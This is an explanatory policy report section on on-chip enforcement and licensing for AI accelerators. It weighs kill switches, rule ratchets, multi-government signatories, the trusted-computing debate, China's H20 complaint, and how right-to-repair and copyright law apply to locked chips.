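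Chips with new enforcement circuits would also still be in use after a deadline for quantum-resistant signatures. An executive order from June 2026 requires high-value and high-impact systems to use these signatures by 2031. CNAS estimates that the chips would first go on sale between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. With a working life of five years, the first ones would be checking signatures until sometime between 2033 and 2035.

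Choosing a quantum-resistant algorithm now would help, and Petrie and Aarne recommend it. But Schneier notes in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that these algorithms are all relatively new. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says in *Cryptographic agility* (2026) that cryptography is developing faster than people are used to, and advises building systems that can change algorithms.

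A firmware update can replace the algorithm that checks licences, but not the small program that checks the update itself, which is in permanent memory. If that program's algorithm were broken, an attacker could sign firmware as easily as the manufacturer. Petrie's mix of designs would help protect the security blocks. If 500 blocks used elliptic curves and 500 used a quantum-resistant method, an attacker who could forge the first kind of signature would still have to get past the other 500 blocks, and honest owners could carry on as before.

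### Rules that can only loosen

Rules that are hard to change also protect owners. A company that buys accelerators to use for five years has good reason to worry that an update will halve what they are allowed to do or make them send usage reports to the authorities. Requiring every approver to sign an update gives owners some protection, because each state can veto a rule aimed at its own companies. But it also lets the state most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules can be.

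Aarne and Petrie describe a stronger protection, a ratchet that lets rules become more permissive but never stricter. It needs no special technology, because if updates are voluntary, owners will install only those that leave them better off. However, regulators then can't tighten a rule when new evidence shows it is too weak, or force anyone to fix a flaw.

A ratchet works best if the first rules are strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine governments responding to a serious AI incident by blocking all large workloads on new chips, then permitting particular kinds as they prove safe. Owners would gain from each update, so they would have a reason to install it. But because algorithms keep improving, even a strict initial threshold would eventually let dangerous work through.

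A limit that nobody can raise or lower protects owners less well. If American chips had enforced the 10²⁶ threshold from the October 2023 executive order as a permanent cap, they would have kept blocking larger training runs after the president rescinded the order in January 2025.

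## Owner control and the right to repair

An accelerator can keep its owner's work completely private and still stop because someone else decided it should. Local enforcement therefore addresses the objection to governments looking inside data centres, but not the objection that whoever pays for a chip should decide what it does.

*What Does It Mean for Your Computer to Be Loyal?*, from the GNU Project, which develops free software, separately requires that a loyal computer not do any "disloyal communication" and not have a "disloyal programmable facility". A FlexHEG device enforcing a ruleset would meet the first requirement because it reveals nothing about the owner's work, but it would fail the second if outsiders could change the rules against the owner's wishes.

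### China's complaint about the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, an accelerator Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited unnamed American AI experts and said that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking, locating and remotely disabling its chips (Tang 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). It also mentioned that US lawmakers wanted tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips let anyone access or control them remotely. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that Chinese law does not usually treat a summons as a penalty.

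The complaint came about two weeks after the US government let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China, where the company expected to sell hundreds of thousands more. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that by 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work.

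Claims from unnamed experts are weak evidence of a backdoor, and China has its own chip industry to promote. But the regulators could point to a real American proposal, the Chip Security Act. Although the bill had made no progress in Congress at that point, it was already giving foreign buyers a reason to distrust the chips.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

In a statement against kill switches and backdoors, Nvidia argued that such controls would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would damage trust in American technology. Nvidia's processors are used in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, so a fault in a shared control could do harm far outside AI laboratories. When researchers found two serious processor flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, governments and companies worked together to remove them. Nvidia thinks the law rightly requires companies to fix vulnerabilities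 and not create them.

Nvidia cites the Clipper chip, for which the US government kept copies of the encryption keys, as a historical example. It says that researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, that the stored keys gave attackers a central target, and that the mere existence of government access made users less confident.

The company also rejects a comparison with phone features that let owners find or erase their phones remotely, because those features are optional software under the user's control. It compares a chip with a hardware kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

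Nvidia has a commercial interest in all this. A chip that Washington could switch off would be hard to sell in China, and a licensing scheme would add costs and make Nvidia share the blame when a customer's chips stopped. That doesn't make its arguments wrong, but several of them are aimed at a secret backdoor. They apply less well to a scheme whose design and rules are public:

| Nvidia's argument | Secret backdoor | Open, documented licence scheme |
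|---|---|---|
| Owners don't know about the control | applies | does not apply |
| Companies should fix flaws, not create them | applies | applies to mistakes in the scheme, but the lock itself is a declared function |
| A single weakness can affect every chip | applies | applies if all the chips depend on one key or one authority |
| Buyers lose confidence in American technology | applies | applies to foreign buyers if only the United States issues licences |
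| Owners can't turn the control off | applies | applies in full |

The argument about hackers also depends on how the switch works. If chips stop when they receive a signed command, a thief with the signing key can stop every chip. Under a licence scheme, the same theft would let chips run without permission, which would harm the regulator but not directly harm owners. To stop the chips, an attacker would have to cut off the supply of licences until the owners' reserves ran out. However, Rohlf (2024) points out that protected areas inside processors have often had security flaws, so adding a lock could give attackers another way in.

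The Clipper comparison is also only partly fair. Clipper's stored keys could reveal private conversations, whereas a licensing key can't decrypt anything. But Clipper's best-known flaw is awkward for supporters of chip licensing, because the mechanism failed against the people it was meant to control. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could keep Clipper's encryption while defeating the government's access.

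Nvidia's strongest objection is that a kill switch gives someone other than the owner control over the chip, like a car whose parking brake can be set remotely by someone other than the driver. Publishing the switch's design would not return that control to the owner. Companies buy kill switches that they control themselves. Axios describes one from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that lets an operator halt a single AI agent or a whole company account. But Nvidia's position has become less clear since it decided to require some foreign cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence. Those customers will know about the monitoring, but they can no longer decline it and remain in good standing with Nvidia.

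### The argument over "trusted computing"

People had a similar argument about personal computers in the early 2000s. An alliance that included Microsoft, Intel and IBM promoted "trusted computing", in which a security chip recorded a hash of the hardware and software a computer started with. If the combination was approved, the chip released the keys to protected files. It could also attest to outsiders that the computer was running approved software. A film company could then send a film only to computers whose software prevented copying.

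Anderson (2003), a security researcher at Cambridge, objected in *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* that this transferred ultimate control of a computer from its owner to whoever had written its software. He expected the companies running the system to gain huge power, which courts and governments could then use for censorship. Owners could turn the system off, but they would lose access to their protected files, and he thought the consequences might be intolerable by 2008.

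Stallman, who founded the GNU Project, asked in *Can You Trust Your Computer?* whom a computer should take its orders from. He warned that programs would keep downloading new rules and that some functions would stop if the owner refused them. By the time the rules became worse, the owner might depend on the program too much to give it up.

Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Schoen accepted in *Trusted Computing* (2003) that new hardware could make computers more secure. He objected that attestation worked equally well for protecting owners from viruses and for enforcing other people's rules against owners. He proposed an "Owner Override", which would let an owner sitting at the computer make it attest to any software they liked, whatever it was actually running. A virus could not use the override, so attestation would still expose changes that the owner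 didn't know about.

These warnings came true slowly and only in part. In a 2015 postscript, Stallman wrote that the security chips then in PCs had totally failed to enforce copying restrictions and were not dangerous. In 2022 he added that a newer version could do what he had feared. By then, Google's checks already prevented some banking apps from running on a modified version of Android.

### Applying the critique to AI chips

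A regulator can't adopt Schoen's override for AI chips. If owners could make a chip attest to the official ruleset while it ran something else, the attestation would be useless against anyone who wanted to cheat. Schoen acknowledged that his override would rule out controlling what an adversary does with data on the adversary's own computer, and on-chip enforcement is meant to provide that kind of control. The override would suit a company that used the Princeton throttle to control its own AI agents, because the company would have no reason to deceive its own safety system.

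Governments therefore have to defend the lock by pointing to the harm it prevents. Anderson reports that Roger Needham, who directed Microsoft's research in Europe, offered a mild defence using the example of a car's odometer, which sellers should not be able to alter. This protects the next buyer, much as a limit on training runs would protect the public. The limit is harder to defend because people agree that odometer fraud is harmful but disagree about whether large training runs are.

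Stallman's warning about changing rules applies almost exactly to FlexHEG's compulsory updates. The fears about censorship apply less well, because a cap on link speed or FLOP can't single out a document or an opinion. A signed list of approved programs is closer to what the critics feared, because whoever signed it could leave out a competitor's software. Anderson and Schoen both expected companies to use trusted computing against competitors.

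Anderson also foresaw the Chinese complaint. He told a meeting of the alliance in Berlin that a future American president might have two red buttons, one to launch missiles at China and one to turn off all its PCs, and asked which the Chinese would fear more. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* makes a similar argument about AI chips and compares the worry with rumours that the F-35 fighter jet has an American kill switch. The jet has no such switch, but the United States controls parts of its supply chain.

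Companies that own Nvidia accelerators already depend on American firmware and spare parts. A cluster cut off from these would deteriorate over months or years, whereas losing its licences could stop it within a week.

### Repairing, reselling and studying a locked chip

Anderson gave the example of printers that reject other companies' ink cartridges. A fixed set of accelerators would reject replacement chips in a similar way. If only the manufacturer can admit a new chip to a pod, it can set the price of the repair and decide who carries it out.

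The manufacturer also controls how long the owner waits for a replacement chip to be admitted. At the failure rate assumed earlier, a pod of 256 chips loses about five a year. If each admission took three days and the rest of the pod kept working, the owner would lose 15 days of one chip's work a year. If the whole pod had to stop until the replacement was admitted, the owner would lose 15 days of all 256 chips' work, or 4% of the year. The manufacturer could give independent repairers their own keys for admitting parts, but that would increase the number of keys that could be stolen.

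Repairs inside a FlexHEG enclosure are even harder, because opening it erases the device's secrets and might permanently disable the accelerator. An independent technician could replace the whole unit but not a faulty component inside it.

Petrie's firmware licences name a chip, not its owner, so they don't directly prevent resale. But the buyer will need new licences, and an authority that asks who owns each chip could block a sale by refusing to license the new owner. A chip with 100 spare fuses that uses one for each 18-day licence runs out of fuses after about five years, when its first owner may well want to sell it. The buyer might then get a chip that doesn't run.

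Some people outside data centres buy old server hardware. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten built a home computer from it in 2016 because it cost much less than new hardware of the same power. The commenter did not want "DRM on my hardware", meaning digital locks like those on films and music. One comment is little evidence of the size of this market, but someone who builds a single computer at home has little leverage with a licensing authority.

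Secure boot prevents owners from running their own firmware, even if the manufacturer publishes the source code. They can't fix a bug in a chip that the manufacturer no longer supports, or remove a function they don't want. Anderson described the same problem with free software in 2003. Anyone could modify the code, but the modified version would not work with protected programs without a new certificate. A manufacturer could allow independent firmware in a restricted mode, in which separate circuits keep the chip's fast links off. That would be enough for many experiments on a single chip but useless for research on large clusters.

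### When the licensing authority closes or refuses

The owner of a licensed chip depends on a licensing authority that may not last as long as the chip. A legislature could stop funding the authority, or sanctions could forbid it from dealing with owners in a particular country. If 10,000 accelerators sat idle as a result, their owner would lose $480,000 of rental value a day, or $14.4 million in 30 days, at the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed.

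CNAS (2024) gives a narrow example of when to refuse a licence, in which the owner is found to have acquired the chip in violation of an export control agreement. But the signature check doesn't limit the authority to that reason. The authority could also refuse a licence because the owner had offended a minister, and the chip would stop in the same way.

The authority would also make mistakes. Under Petrie's sample licence, a million chips running all year would need about 57 million licences. If the authority wrongly refused one in 100,000, it would stop about 570 chips a year.

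To prepare for the authority's possible closure, the manufacturer could sign a final version of the firmware without the licence check and leave it with several trustees to release if that happened. This wouldn't work for Petrie's security blocks, since their checks are in the circuits. The trustees would instead need copies of the private key to keep signing licences. In both cases, the trustees would hold something that could unlock every chip at once, so protecting it would be as important as protecting the authority's own key.

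### What repair law covers

Right-to-repair laws generally require manufacturers to make parts, tools and repair information available to owners and independent repairers. Techdirt's *Colorado Sees First Lawsuit Under ‘Right To Repair’ Law* (2026) lists eight US states that have passed such laws: Massachusetts, New York, Texas, Minnesota, Colorado, California, Oregon and Washington. Tech Care Association's *Right to Repair in 2026* (2026) reports new laws in Connecticut and Kansas.

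Several of these laws do little for data centre owners. The Texas law took effect on 1 September 2026 and covers electronics sold to consumers at a wholesale price of at least $50, according to Nordqvist's *Texas repair law expands access to electronics parts and tools* (2026). New York's law excludes equipment that manufacturers sell only under contracts with businesses or governments, which is how they sell many AI servers.

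Colorado's 2024 law covers most technology and might reach further. Bode (2026) reports that a repair company has sued three manufacturers under it: Toast (payment terminals), Owl Labs (meeting cameras) and Blackmagic Design (digital camera equipment). Businesses use all of these products, so the cases may help show how far the law protects commercial owners, although the claims are only allegations so far.

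#### Oregon's limits on parts pairing

Oregon's law comes closest to addressing the problem of the locked pod. It restricts parts pairing, in which a manufacturer uses software to tie a component to a particular device. For consumer electronics made after 1 January 2025, the manufacturer may not use pairing to stop an owner or independent repairer from installing a working replacement, or to make the device perform worse with it. A fixed set that kept out replacement chips would prevent such replacements, but the law covers only equipment generally used for personal, family or household purposes, so it doesn't apply to an accelerator in a data centre.

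State repair laws could cover more in the future. Bode cites a count of more than 50 repair bills introduced in 22 states in 2026. But if Congress required a lock on AI chips, the federal requirement would override any conflicting state law.

#### The European directive

EU countries had to apply Directive 2024/1799 from 31 July 2026. It obliges manufacturers to repair certain products on request. It also bans hardware or software techniques that impede repair, unless the manufacturer has a legitimate and objective reason. The directive protects consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession, so a cloud company can't rely on it, even though the products covered include servers and data storage equipment. A manufacturer could also argue that complying with a security law was a legitimate reason for the lock.

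#### Section 1201 of US copyright law

Repair laws set out what manufacturers must provide, but Section 1201 bans owners from bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted work, including software. The Library of Congress grants exemptions every three years on the advice of the Copyright Office. The current exemptions date from October 2024, and the Tech Care Association reports that the next round has begun.

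The repair exemptions cover consumer devices, vehicles, medical devices and the food-preparation equipment that shops and restaurants use. Campaigners had asked for a general exemption for commercial and industrial equipment, including business computing systems, but the Copyright Office supported one only for the food equipment. The repair exemptions would therefore not cover a company that bypassed the firmware lock on an AI server to repair it.

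Researchers have more freedom because a separate exemption allows good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices, subject to conditions. It could cover a university testing an AI chip's lock, but it doesn't allow anyone to sell tools for bypassing the lock.

However, Section 1201 may not protect every kind of lock. Anderson mentioned a court order that the printer maker Lexmark had won against the sale of chips that let other cartridges work in its printers. An appeals court overturned the order in 2004, partly because Lexmark's lock did not really control access to its software, which any buyer could read from the printer's memory. Petrie's security blocks control the use of circuits, so copyright law might not stop an owner from disabling them. Legislators who wanted to prevent that would have to ban it directly.

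### Which replies meet which objections

Supporters of on-chip enforcement can offer owners several protections. Each one meets a different part of the complaint:

| Reply | Objections it meets | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed minimum use | A closed or hostile authority can stop all work; small laboratories need permission; old chips lose all their value | Owners still need permission for their largest projects |
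| Several signatories | One government can switch off other countries' chips | Most countries would have no signature |
| Appeal and compensation | Owners pay for mistaken or unfair refusals | The chips may stand idle during the appeal |
| Open design | The chip may contain a secret backdoor | Owners can read the firmware but can't change it |
| Locks only on the largest data-centre chips | Hospitals, gamers and home users lose control too | A government can extend the rule later |
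| Consent in exchange for export access | Governments impose the lock without agreement | Buyers may have no good alternative |

None of them would satisfy Stallman, who objects to any computer that enforces other people's rules on its owner.

#### Guaranteed minimum use

If the authority closed, a baseline ruleset would protect companies that run models much better than companies that train them. Suppose the baseline allowed any work on clusters of up to 64 chips. An owner of 10,000 H100s could divide them into 156 clusters, each with 5,120 GB of memory, enough to hold several copies of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 at one byte per parameter. The company could continue to serve its users, but it could no longer use all its chips for a single training run. If the baseline also required clusters to accept replacement chips, owners could still make repairs.

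#### Several signatories

If several governments hold signing keys, the scheme's designers have to choose how many must sign each licence. Suppose there are five governments, and each is unable to sign on 2% of days, independently of the others:

| Signatures each licence needs | Governments that must refuse to stop an owner | Chance that too few can sign on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | about 1 in 300 million |
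| 2 | 4 | about 1 in 1.3 million |
| 3 | 3 | about 1 in 13,000 |
| 4 | 2 | about 1 in 260 |
| 5 | 1 | about 1 in 10 |

Requiring few signatures for a licence protects owners but makes the rule easier to evade. If a licence needed only two, any two friendly governments could approve a forbidden project. The designers can choose a different number for changing the rules. If a licence needed two signatures and a stricter rule needed four, no single government could stop a chip or tighten the limit.

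Petrie and colleagues argue that requiring approval from several major states would make it hard for any of them to use the rules for its own political ends. The requirement offers less protection if those states agree on rules that favor them over everyone else.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters and China about 15%, which leaves about a tenth for all other countries. If only the largest owners of computing power held keys, most countries would have to follow rules they had no part in making. Gomes favours a multilateral body with a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such a body would give smaller countries a voice, but each would still want to know how many votes were needed to stop its chips.

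#### Appeal and compensation

An appeal fully protects an owner only if the chips keep running until the appeal is decided. But if the authority had to keep issuing licences during a 30-day appeal, the 32,000-chip run in the earlier example could complete a third of its 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than three times the EU's threshold.

As a compromise, the authority could let the chips run at half speed during the appeal and compensate the owner if the refusal was wrong. An owner of 10,000 chips that each rent for $2 per hour would lose $7.2 million in rental value over 30 days at half speed. Having to pay this compensation might also make the authority more careful. A foreign owner might not trust the authority's own courts to award it, so an international scheme would probably need independent arbitrators.

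#### Open designs

Publishing the design lets owners and rival governments look for hidden functions, but it doesn't prove that the factory followed the design, a problem Schoen raised in 2003. He noted that security hardware is especially hard to trust because it handles secrets and could leak them in its own attestation messages. Large states could afford to take apart a sample of finished devices, as FlexHEG's designers propose, but most owners would have to rely on the results.

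#### Limiting the lock to data-centre chips

If governments locked only high-end data-centre chips, CT scanners and games consoles would be unaffected. Nvidia's warning about medical and traffic systems would then apply only where those systems rent computing power from a locked data centre. Petrie and colleagues expect their scheme to work only for the most powerful AI anyway, because some people will always have access to other chips.

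The limit might not last. The October 2023 export rule already covered the RTX 4090, a gaming card. At the rate of algorithmic progress cited earlier, a task that needs a large cluster today would need less than a hundredth of the computing in five years, and a government worried about that task would want to lock smaller machines too. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends a plan that would let the United States and China know where all the AI chips are. Critics had called the plan a "global panopticon". The reader with the home server was more worried about a suggestion that phone and laptop chips might one day be modified so they could not train AI.

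#### Consent in exchange for export access

A government could also offer locked chips to buyers who can't get unlocked ones. Petrie and colleagues suggest that secure, verifiable hardware could allow exports to countries the United States trusts less. Their example was a January 2025 US export framework, which the Trump administration withdrew that May. CNAS argues that on-chip mechanisms could reduce the risk that customers turn away from American suppliers.

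The exchange could include access to AI models. Petrie and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a developer would let another state run a powerful model on that state's own FlexHEG devices. The state could use the model in private, and the developer could not withdraw it, but the state could not copy the model or remove its safeguards.

Schoen was sceptical of defences based on consent. Trusted computing was voluntary too, but he expected owners to face enormous pressure to accept it. AI companies may face similar pressure because they have few suppliers to choose from. Whether the exchange is fair depends largely on what the buyer could have bought otherwise. A company that previously could not buy any advanced accelerators gains from being offered locked ones, but one that could already buy unlocked chips loses control and gets nothing in return.

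An owner's consent to a chip's original rules doesn't cover rules added later, as Stallman warned. A sales contract could list the changes that updates may make and give the owner a refund if an update went further. Second-hand buyers would need the same right, or the protection would end when the first owner sold the chips.
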